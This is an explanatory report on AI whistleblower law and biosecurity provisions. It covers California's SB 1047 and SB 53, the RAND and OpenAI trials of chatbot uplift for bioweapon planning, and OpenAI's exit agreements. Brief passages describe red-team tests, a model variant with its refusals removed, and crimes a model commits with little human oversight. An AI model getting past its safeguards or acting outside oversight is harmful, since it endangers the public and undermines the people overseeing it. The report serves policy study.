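# Whistleblower protections and biosecurity provisions in AI legislation

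## What whistleblower law protects and how AI laws address biological weapons

Whistleblower protections forbid employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. Biosecurity provisions aim to keep people from making or releasing dangerous pathogens and toxins. Since 2024, legislators have put both into laws and bills on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies train with enormous computing power. California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York, Illinois and the European Union also have rules, and several bills are before the US Congress. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the state laws with the EU's Code of Practice and found that all of them cover catastrophic risks.

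Whistleblower protections grew out of labor law, and biosecurity provisions out of public health and arms control. They now appear in the same statutes largely because a developer's own staff are likely to be the first to learn that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Five questions for any whistleblower law

Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that American states and the federal government have had whistleblower laws for decades, with very uneven results. Much of the unevenness comes from differences in whom the laws protect, what those people may report, to whom they may report it, how sure they must be, and what they can win if their employer retaliates. *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards* is a useful benchmark. It is a checklist from the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a nonpartisan office that advises the US House of Representatives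 on whistleblowing.

Nearly every statute protects current employees. The Ombuds checklist also covers former employees, job applicants, volunteers and shareholders. In AI, the pressing need is to protect contractors. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the think tank LawAI, points out that frontier companies often rely on them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

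Protection also depends on what the report is about. A protected disclosure is a report that the statute covers. If the statute doesn't cover a report, the employer may be free to fire the person who made it. Some statutes protect only reports of lawbreaking, while others also cover reports of gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or danger to the public.

To be protected, a disclosure must also go to a recipient the law recognizes, usually a supervisor, a regulator or the police. The Ombuds office would protect public statements too, unless the information is classified or a statute prohibits its release, but many laws do not protect a worker who goes to a newspaper.

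Whistleblower laws commonly require a worker to have a "reasonable belief" that the report is true, meaning that a person in the worker's position could sensibly have thought so. A worker who meets this test keeps the protection even if the report proves wrong. A "good faith" test is easier to meet because it requires only honesty.

Remedies include reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal fees, but a worker first has to prove retaliation, and the employer usually holds the records. The Ombuds checklist therefore splits the burden of proof. The worker has to show that their report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer then has to show, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

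OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, also handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 statutes. Most of the complaints that succeed are settled without a formal finding. According to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, these complaints produced 891 favorable outcomes in fiscal year 2023. Of those, 868 were settlements, and in the other 23 OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated.

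### Dangers that break no law

The contrast is clearest between California and New York, which each have a whistleblower law that applies across industries and predates any statute on frontier AI. The table compares section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, with section 740 of New York's Labor Law, from the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*.

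| | California, section 1102.5 | New York, section 740 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees, including one whose relative blew the whistle | Employees, former employees and individual contractors |
| What they may report | Violations of federal, state or local law | Violations of law, and any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" |
| To whom | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A supervisor or a public body, usually the supervisor first |
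| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief |
| Remedy | Legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 that goes to the employee, on top of other remedies | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for willful retaliation |

The second row matters most for AI. A company can do something dangerous without breaking any rule, especially when legislators have not caught up with a new technology. In California, section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports such a danger, because there is no violation to point to. LawAI considers this a serious weakness because novel AI risks often do not amount to clear violations. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* argues that someone who reasonably believes a model gravely threatens the public should not have to find a statute before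 calling the government.

One argument for the narrower rule is that a court can check an alleged violation against the text of a law, whereas danger is a matter of judgment. Another is that a wide definition may bring in reports that nobody can use. Federal agencies have this problem. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, told GAO that two individuals had sent more than 14,000 tips in fiscal year 2024. The comparison with the two state laws is loose, though, because the commission pays awards for useful tips and neither law does.

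New York also has its own safeguards against frivolous reports. The danger must be substantial and specific. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable chance to fix the problem. This duty does not apply when the danger is imminent and serious, evidence is likely to be concealed or destroyed, a child's welfare is threatened, someone is at risk of physical harm, or the supervisor already knows and will not act. A court can also order an employee who brings a baseless suit to pay the employer's legal fees. These safeguards seem reasonable, and they do not require anyone to prove that a law was broken.

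Company policy is a poor substitute for the missing law. A draft report from California's working group on frontier AI seemed to suggest that whistleblowers who report a danger should be protected only if the company has violated its own policies. LawAI objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

Section 1102.5 does not apply to action against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a developer might well argue that its internal test results are trade secrets. The $10,000 penalty is also tiny for large AI companies. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size takes in $10,000 in under eleven minutes. A lawsuit for damages is the more serious threat, as LawAI acknowledges.

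Federal law does not fill the gap. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of substantial and specific dangers, which courts have not limited to catastrophes, but Tech Policy Press notes that the act protects only government employees. Congress has legislated for private companies one industry at a time. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* lists separate statutes for railroads, food companies and workplace safety, among others. Some of these statutes protect reports of dangerous conditions that violate no law, so a similar rule for AI would have precedents.

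Technology workers have no whistleblower statute of their own. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* suggests that they may be able to use the Occupational Safety and Health Act or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, if the facts of their case fit. Deadlines for filing retaliation claims vary widely. A worker has 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, while a federal employee has three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act.

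Protection can also depend on which agency receives the report. The Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers, invites tips from the public but told GAO that it has no statutory authority to protect tipsters from retaliation. An engineer in California who reported a deceptive safety claim to the commission would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers violations of federal law. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes both SB 53 and a pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as meaningful expansions of older whistleblower law.

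### Uplift, and where a law can act

Legislators worry about biological weapons in particular because a contagious pathogen copies itself, so a small release can do harm out of proportion to the effort behind it. In SB 53's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature names biological attacks, hacking and loss of control as possible dangers of advanced AI.

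How much an AI model adds to that danger depends on its uplift, meaning how much more a person can do toward a harmful goal with the model than with other tools, such as a search engine. A chatbot that repeats a textbook provides little uplift because people can already read the textbook, but one that works out why an experiment keeps failing may provide a lot, because that advice normally comes from an experienced colleague. Uplift also depends on the user. A beginner may gain a lot from explanations that a trained virologist does not need, yet still lack the materials and laboratory skills to use them. SB 53 roughly reflects this idea by excluding risks from information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

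Two kinds of AI raise concerns about biological weapons. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text and can answer questions, write code and help plan a project. The main concern is that they could enable more people to attempt a biological attack. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences, and can predict how a molecule will behave or propose new ones. Scientists use them to look for medicines and useful enzymes, but the fear is that a skilled user could design something more harmful than anything found in nature.

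A law written for general-purpose models can easily miss biological design tools. SB 53, for example, applies to models with broad training data and general uses, and only to those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A tool trained only on protein sequences would probably not be covered, whatever its size, because its data and uses are too narrow. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a general-purpose model can operate a design tool for someone who could not run it unaided.

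Between an idea and a weapon there are three points at which a law can act.

- **The model and its developer.** A law can require the company to test for dangerous capabilities, publish its safety procedures, report incidents and leave whistleblowers alone. These duties reach the few companies at the frontier, and can miss a small laboratory with a specialized tool.
- **The biological data.** Legislators can restrict access to the most sensitive data, such as measurements of which genetic changes make a virus spread more easily, so that fewer models learn from it. Such a rule would do little about data already in wide circulation.
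- **The order for synthetic DNA.** Many designs are harmless until someone turns them into physical genetic material, which laboratories commonly buy from commercial suppliers. Synthesis screening means checking the sequence and the customer before filling the order. It works whether or not the customer used AI, but not against a buyer who finds a supplier that does not check.

Each measure covers some routes that the others leave open, which is a reason to use more than one. Whistleblower provisions in AI laws depend on people inside the developer.

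### What the evaluator may report

Those people can learn of a model's dangers before anyone else because developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, when the public has no access and a regulator may not know that the model exists. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of an early draft of SB 53, argued that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these systems without information from insiders. The bill's sponsors told the committee that researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know of a serious risk, but that company contracts might stop them from reporting it.

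Suppose an evaluator at a frontier developer finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help toward making a pathogen. No law forbids the model, and the managers continue as before after reading the results.

California's section 1102.5 would protect an evaluator's report to the state attorney general only if the evaluator had reasonable cause to believe that the company was also breaking a law. New York law could protect a report based on the danger alone, if the evaluator reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific and had first raised it with a supervisor or met an exception to that requirement. An individual contractor would have the same protection in New York, but would be covered by the California section only if a court treated the contractor as an employee.

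An evaluator employed by an outside testing organization is in an even weaker position. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that these researchers have a contract with their own organization but not with the developer, so a law that protects a developer's employees and contractors may not cover them. New York's law has a similar problem because it protects reports about a practice "of the employer", and here the dangerous practice is the developer's.

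SB 53 also protects some of the developer's own employees when they report a danger that breaks no law. They must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must result from a "catastrophic risk". The statute's list of such risks includes expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, so the evaluator in the example has a good claim to protection. But there must also be a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The evaluator therefore needs reasonable grounds for a view about casualties as well as about what the model can do. If the likely toll were a dozen people, the evaluator would have to rely on section 1102.5 and identify a law that the company had broken.

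## 2023 to mid-2024: silenced employees and the first warnings about biological weapons

The United States had no state or federal statute on frontier AI in 2023, when company executives began warning Congress that chatbots might help someone build a biological weapon. About a year later, lawmakers learned, mostly from journalists and people who had quit, how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, treated departing employees.

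### Executives warn Congress

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI could help unskilled people develop biological weapons. He argued that some steps in making such a weapon depend on knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or through a search engine. According to Fox News, he told the senators that Anthropic had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts.

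The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* reports that Amodei, extrapolating from the models of the day, saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would supply the missing pieces and let many more people carry out large-scale attacks. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before the public could use them. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) describes concern among both Democrats and Republicans.

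Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified to the same subcommittee that May and offered more reassurance. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of a later hearing, Senator Josh Hawley quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI tested any new system extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing it.

Senators had little way to check either account. Researchers had already gotten chatbots to give information about biological threats, but nobody had yet published a study measuring how much chatbots helped people compared with having only the internet.

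### What Executive Order 14110 required

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. Until the government issued guidance on testing, they also had to share the results of any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons.

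The order set two interim computing thresholds. One covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure SB 53 later adopted. The other, a thousand times lower at 10^23, covered models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Biological design tools are usually much smaller than general-purpose chatbots, so the lower threshold could cover some that SB 53 misses.

Both thresholds were provisional. The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted that the requirements might not affect most AI systems, but that the department could change the technical conditions and so cover more models.

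Biology came up in several other parts of the executive order, including one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treated this as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major concern for AI safety.

The reporting requirements rested on an executive order, which a president could revoke. Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, urged Congress in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) to put them into statute. Congress did not do so, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

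### Two trials in January 2024

Two trials tried to supply the missing comparison with the internet. Both tested models that are now long out of date.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise at RAND, a policy research organization. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack, with three teams assigned to each of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot, either "LLM A" or "LLM B", which the report does not identify. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

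Eight experts then judged the plans, four on the biology and four on the operation. They scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met to discuss their differences, and scored it again. The researchers combined the biology and operations scores using a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that strong logistics could not make up for unworkable biology. One team with a chatbot scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a combined score of 2.37, compared with about 2.9 under an ordinary average.

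Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The p-value for that gap was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. None of the plans was good enough for a real attacker to use.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) used more people and shorter tasks. The company recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Each participant worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks that followed the stages of creating and releasing a biological threat. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had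 used the model.

| Trial | Group | Measure | Average change with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Teams with LLM A | Viability of the plan, 9-point scale | +0.12 |
| Mouton and colleagues | Teams with LLM B | Viability of the plan, 9-point scale | −0.56 |
| OpenAI | Experts | Accuracy, 10-point scale | +0.88 |
| OpenAI | Experts | Completeness, 10-point scale | +0.82 |
| OpenAI | Students | Accuracy, 10-point scale | +0.25 |
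| OpenAI | Students | Completeness, 10-point scale | +0.41 |

None of these differences was statistically significant by the researchers' own tests. OpenAI also found no sign that GPT-4 saved time or led people to more innovative answers.

### Reading a result that is not significant

A result like this means that the data cannot rule out chance, as is common in small studies, not that the true effect is zero. RAND compared eight teams with four. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about one point in either direction, so it could easily have missed a benefit of half a point. Walsh (2024) made the general point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences might have been significant with many more participants.

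OpenAI's result also depended on a statistical choice. A researcher who makes many comparisons will probably find a "significant" one by luck, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. With ten comparisons, for example, each must pass a threshold of 0.5 percent instead of the usual 5 percent. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, which would not have required the correction. Critics objected that the correction had hidden a real effect.

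The correction is standard practice when a study measures several outcomes, as OpenAI's did. But it is meant to prevent false alarms, and OpenAI acknowledged that in a safety test a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm. The trial is best read as weak evidence of a modest benefit for experts, which is close to OpenAI's own summary of "at most a mild uplift".

The trials reveal even less about the unskilled attacker who worried Amodei. In OpenAI's study the experts gained more than the students, but the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. The experts' larger gain could have come from their training or from the missing safeguards. RAND added two teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots. Both had a chatbot, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the fifteen. No similar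 team worked without one, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot helped them.

RAND's last extra team knew chatbots well but lacked experience in biology or operations. It earned the highest score, 5.24. The researchers credited its diligent reading of published scientific papers and concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a chatbot. However, only four experts judged that plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With a similar reduction, the team would not have ranked first.

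Safeguards affected the RAND results too. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and several teams gave up and went back to Google. The trial therefore tested chatbots as the public used them in the summer of 2023, and it is weaker evidence of what the same models could do for someone who got past the refusals.

Neither trial involved laboratory work. OpenAI's team was surprised by how much dangerous information was already online, and suggested that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. RAND's researchers noted that only 36 of the more than 209,000 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years involved biological weapons.

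By mid-2024, those who thought the risk was still speculative had a reasonable case. There was no known attack of this kind, the two trials had found no clear benefit, and nobody had tested the hardest steps. That July, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting models that anyone can download. It wanted the government to keep the option of restricting them and to gather better evidence.

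The case was about the models of the time. DailyAI quoted Mouton as saying that future models might close the gap that current ones could not. In 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), whose title gives its conclusion about newer models.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The January trials depended on researchers being free to publish their findings. In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing staff never to criticize the company.

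Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, obtained the exit agreement and described it on May 17, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduces. The agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for life or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

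Many employers offer severance pay in return for a non-disparagement agreement, and a worker who refuses goes without the extra money. OpenAI's staff, however, stood to lose pay for work they had already done. The secrecy also meant that outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or was not allowed to voice them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership, refused to sign, with nearly $2 million of equity at stake.

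Altman apologized after the report. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity.

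On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company released most of them from the promise not to criticize it. Press coverage and pressure from staff led OpenAI to do this within a week. No regulator had ordered it, and the announcement did not bind other AI companies.

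### The right to warn

On June 4, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME counted 11 signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Carroll Wainwright, who had worked on OpenAI's biological trial and had since left the company, signed by name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

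The signatories argued that companies knew far more than the public about what their models could do and how well the safeguards worked, and had only weak obligations to share it. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stood in the way, and ordinary whistleblower protections focused on illegal activity. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with a person's vested equity.
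2. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. They would let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

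The fourth principle was the most demanding for companies. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an anonymous channel once an adequate one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go public until then. A company could fairly object that the letter does not settle who decides whether the other channels have failed.

It also made a request to companies rather than proposing a law, so a developer that accepted all four principles could later drop them, as it could any other company policy.

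Other OpenAI whistleblowers used existing law, filing complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission in June and writing to its chair, Gary Gensler, on July 1. The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they wanted the commission to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators. Their allegations went beyond the ban on criticism. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024), they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any whistleblower award.

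The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reported that the commission had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the commission had opened an investigation. The complaint also got the attention of Congress. On August 1, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman, worried that the agreements might be stopping employees from making protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024). Other senators asked Altman about the agreements and OpenAI's safety testing, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

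Securities law gave the commission grounds to challenge contracts that kept people from talking to it, but an engineer worried that a model might help make a pathogen would still have needed some connection to a securities violation.

### The Senate hearing of September 2024

The two concerns came together on September 17, 2024, at a hearing of the same Senate subcommittee that had heard Amodei. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses: Toner and former employees of OpenAI (William Saunders), Google (Margaret Mitchell) and Meta (David Evan Harris).

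Saunders had resigned that February after three years at OpenAI and had signed the June letter, which is an appendix to *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). He told the senators that OpenAI gave the restrictive agreement to every departing employee. He asked for a clear point of contact in government and for legal protection that would apply when someone suspected a risk to society, not just a violation of law.

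Mitchell said she had tried to teach herself when an employee could blow the whistle without breaching a confidentiality agreement, and had found no one to ask. She suggested an agency that employees could call with hypothetical questions. As things stood, a worker faced a rich company's lawyers alone and might lose the salary needed to hire a lawyer.

Toner, too, wanted to protect employees who reported dangers that broke no law. Without that protection, they had to guess whether a problem was financial enough to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. As an example of a failed safeguard, Toner described a joint board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to approve releases. According to press reports, Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. That broke an internal process, but an employee who reported it might have struggled to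 name a law that it broke. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, agreed that a strict reading of whistleblower law might not cover a company's failure to build in safety features.

When Hawley asked about Altman's assurances on testing, Toner replied that one could accurately describe OpenAI's activities that way. The harder questions were how much testing was enough and who decided.

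Saunders said that o1, a model OpenAI had released a few days earlier, was the first to show steps toward biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI had published that finding itself. Saunders worried that the company might miss a dangerous capability in later models because, in his view, it had repeatedly put speed of release ahead of rigorous testing.

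Insiders answered the view that the risk was still speculative by arguing that the evidence might change first inside a company, and that protection would be too late if it came only after an attack. They did not need to show that a chatbot could already help a beginner build a weapon. Their argument is a good reason to protect reports but a weaker reason to restrict the models themselves, which requires some evidence that the danger is real.

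Harris worried less about the evidence than about lobbyists weakening bills. He told the senators that voluntary commitments had produced little clear progress and that laws needed to use the word "shall". In California, where he had helped write two bills on deepfakes, he had watched industry lobbyists ask legislators to replace "shall" with "may".

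## 2024: California's SB 1047 and its veto

California's legislature acted before Congress did. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It would have imposed safety duties on AI developers and given their employees whistleblower protections. Both chambers had passed it by August 29, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

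### Which models and which harms

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, that meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of an earlier version, described models so advanced that none were yet known to exist.

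In practice, these thresholds left out biological design tools. SB 1047 had no equivalent of the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order. A specialized tool that cost $5 million to train would have been exempt from the safety duties, however dangerous it was.

Those duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which included the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties", if a covered model caused or materially enabled it. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes that a model commits with little human oversight, if they led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The legislature did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass". The weapons clause also had no dollar threshold as an alternative to mass casualties, so a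 biological attack that closed a city but killed few people would have counted only if a court found it as severe as the other harms in the definition.

The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Developers would therefore have had to consider uplift, which RAND and OpenAI had tried to measure in January 2024.

### What a developer had to do about biological risk

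Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm clearly enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed the protocol. It also had to cover what other people might do to the model later, such as removing its safeguards. The developer would publish a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could ask for the full one.

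The duties that mattered most for biological weapons applied just before release. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and then take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not have released the model. These rules covered any use beyond training and evaluation, so a company would have had to test a new model even before using it in its own business.

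If tests showed that a model could guide a beginner through producing a pathogen, the executive order required the company to tell the federal government. SB 1047 would have required the company to add safeguards and, if those fell short, to withhold the model.

"Reasonable care" means the care a sensible developer would take in the circumstances. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risk, and how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If every developer tested poorly, that comparison would have made a poor test look normal.

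The shutdown and audit requirements had less to do with stopping a dangerous release. A shutdown would help mainly after a danger had been discovered. From 2026, an independent auditor would check each year whether the developer was complying. The audit could expose a company that had skipped its biological tests, but it would not measure the model's capabilities. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's auditing rules and safety guidance, with one of its nine seats reserved for an expert in CBRN weapons.

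For a first violation, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later ones. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a company skipped a test but caused no such harm or threat, the attorney general could still ask a court to order it to comply.

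### Whom the whistleblower section protected

SB 1047's whistleblower section barred developers of covered models, and their contractors and subcontractors, from preventing employees from giving information to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, and from retaliating against those who did. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was violating its safety duties or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law", which would have closed the gap in section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

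The bill's whistleblower protection also applied to models too small to be covered. An employee of a frontier developer could have reported a dangerous biological design tool that the company had no duty to test. But the bill defined critical harm as harm caused or enabled by a covered model or a version of one, so a company's lawyer could have argued that a smaller model could never pose such a risk. A court would probably have rejected that reading because it would have left the words about smaller models with no effect.

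The bill took its basic definition of "employee" from the Labor Code and added two groups:

- corporate officers
- contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers involved in assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm from covered models

The section would have protected ordinary employees regardless of what they worked on. An engineer on an unrelated product who came across alarming test results would have had the same protection as a safety researcher. Contractors would have qualified only if their work dealt with risk, as a freelance red-teamer's does. The section did not mention former employees, although several of the people who had spoken out about OpenAI had already left the company.

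The ban on preventing disclosure extended to terms of employment and attempts to enforce them, so a confidentiality agreement could not have stopped an employee from going to the attorney general. The section protected only reports to the two state officials, so an agreement could still have barred the employee from going to a newspaper. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, called this a careful balance with companies' legitimate interest in their intellectual property. In June they had asked companies for more, including that employees be free to go public if other channels failed. The two officials could, however, publish a complaint or a summary of it, with sensitive information removed, if they thought that would serve the public interest.

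The bill would also have required developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel that employees of contractors and subcontractors working on covered models could use. Workers would have needed only a good-faith belief to report a violation of the safety duties or any other law, misleading statements about the safety protocol, or a failure to tell employees about known risks. The company would have had to update the worker monthly on its investigation and keep the records for seven years. It would also have had to share each report at least quarterly with officers and directors whom the report did not implicate, which would have made it harder for one manager to suppress a warning.

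The remedies were weaker. An employee could ask a court to order an end to the retaliation, but the civil penalty, set by section 1102.5, was at most $10,000.

### A bill that changed during the argument

Some of the best-known objections were to wording that legislators later removed. The table compares the version the Assembly committee analyzed in June with the final text.

| | June 2024 | Final text |
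|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Fine-tuned models covered | 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost | The same computing, and more than $10 million |
| Models the developer must be able to shut down | Every covered model, and modified versions it controls | Only models and versions it controls |
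| Audits | From 2028, a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release | From 2026, an independent audit every year |
| Protected reports to the state | Violations of the bill | Violations of the bill, and unreasonable risks of critical harm |

In a letter to Wiener on August 2, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected that developers would have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury and install a "kill switch" even in models that had left their control. Nine days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), written to a member of Congress, Wiener denied that the kill switch requirement covered such models. The June wording better supported the firm's reading, because its exception for models outside the developer's control applied only to modified versions. The final text matched Wiener's account and dropped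 the reference to perjury.

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) offered to support SB 1047 if legislators changed it. By August 21, they had adopted many of its proposals but not all, and Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was not certain. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested but compared its conduct favorably with that of OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

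### Whether the evidence justified a law

About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill in September. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they warned that the most powerful models might soon bring "expanded access to biological weapons", and argued that companies could feasibly test for such dangers. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems. A month earlier, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) had also supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling it "the bare minimum" and pointing out that it required no license and left companies to assess their own risks.

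Opponents argued that there was too little evidence for the catastrophic risks the bill addressed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models, and that standard tests for critical harm did not yet exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wanted legislators to deal with harms already happening, such as discrimination and deepfakes. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups called the CBRN danger theoretical because no one had yet used an advanced model to cause mass casualties.

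The groups also cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own and so do not threaten humanity's existence. That finding has little bearing on whether a person could misuse a model to make a weapon.
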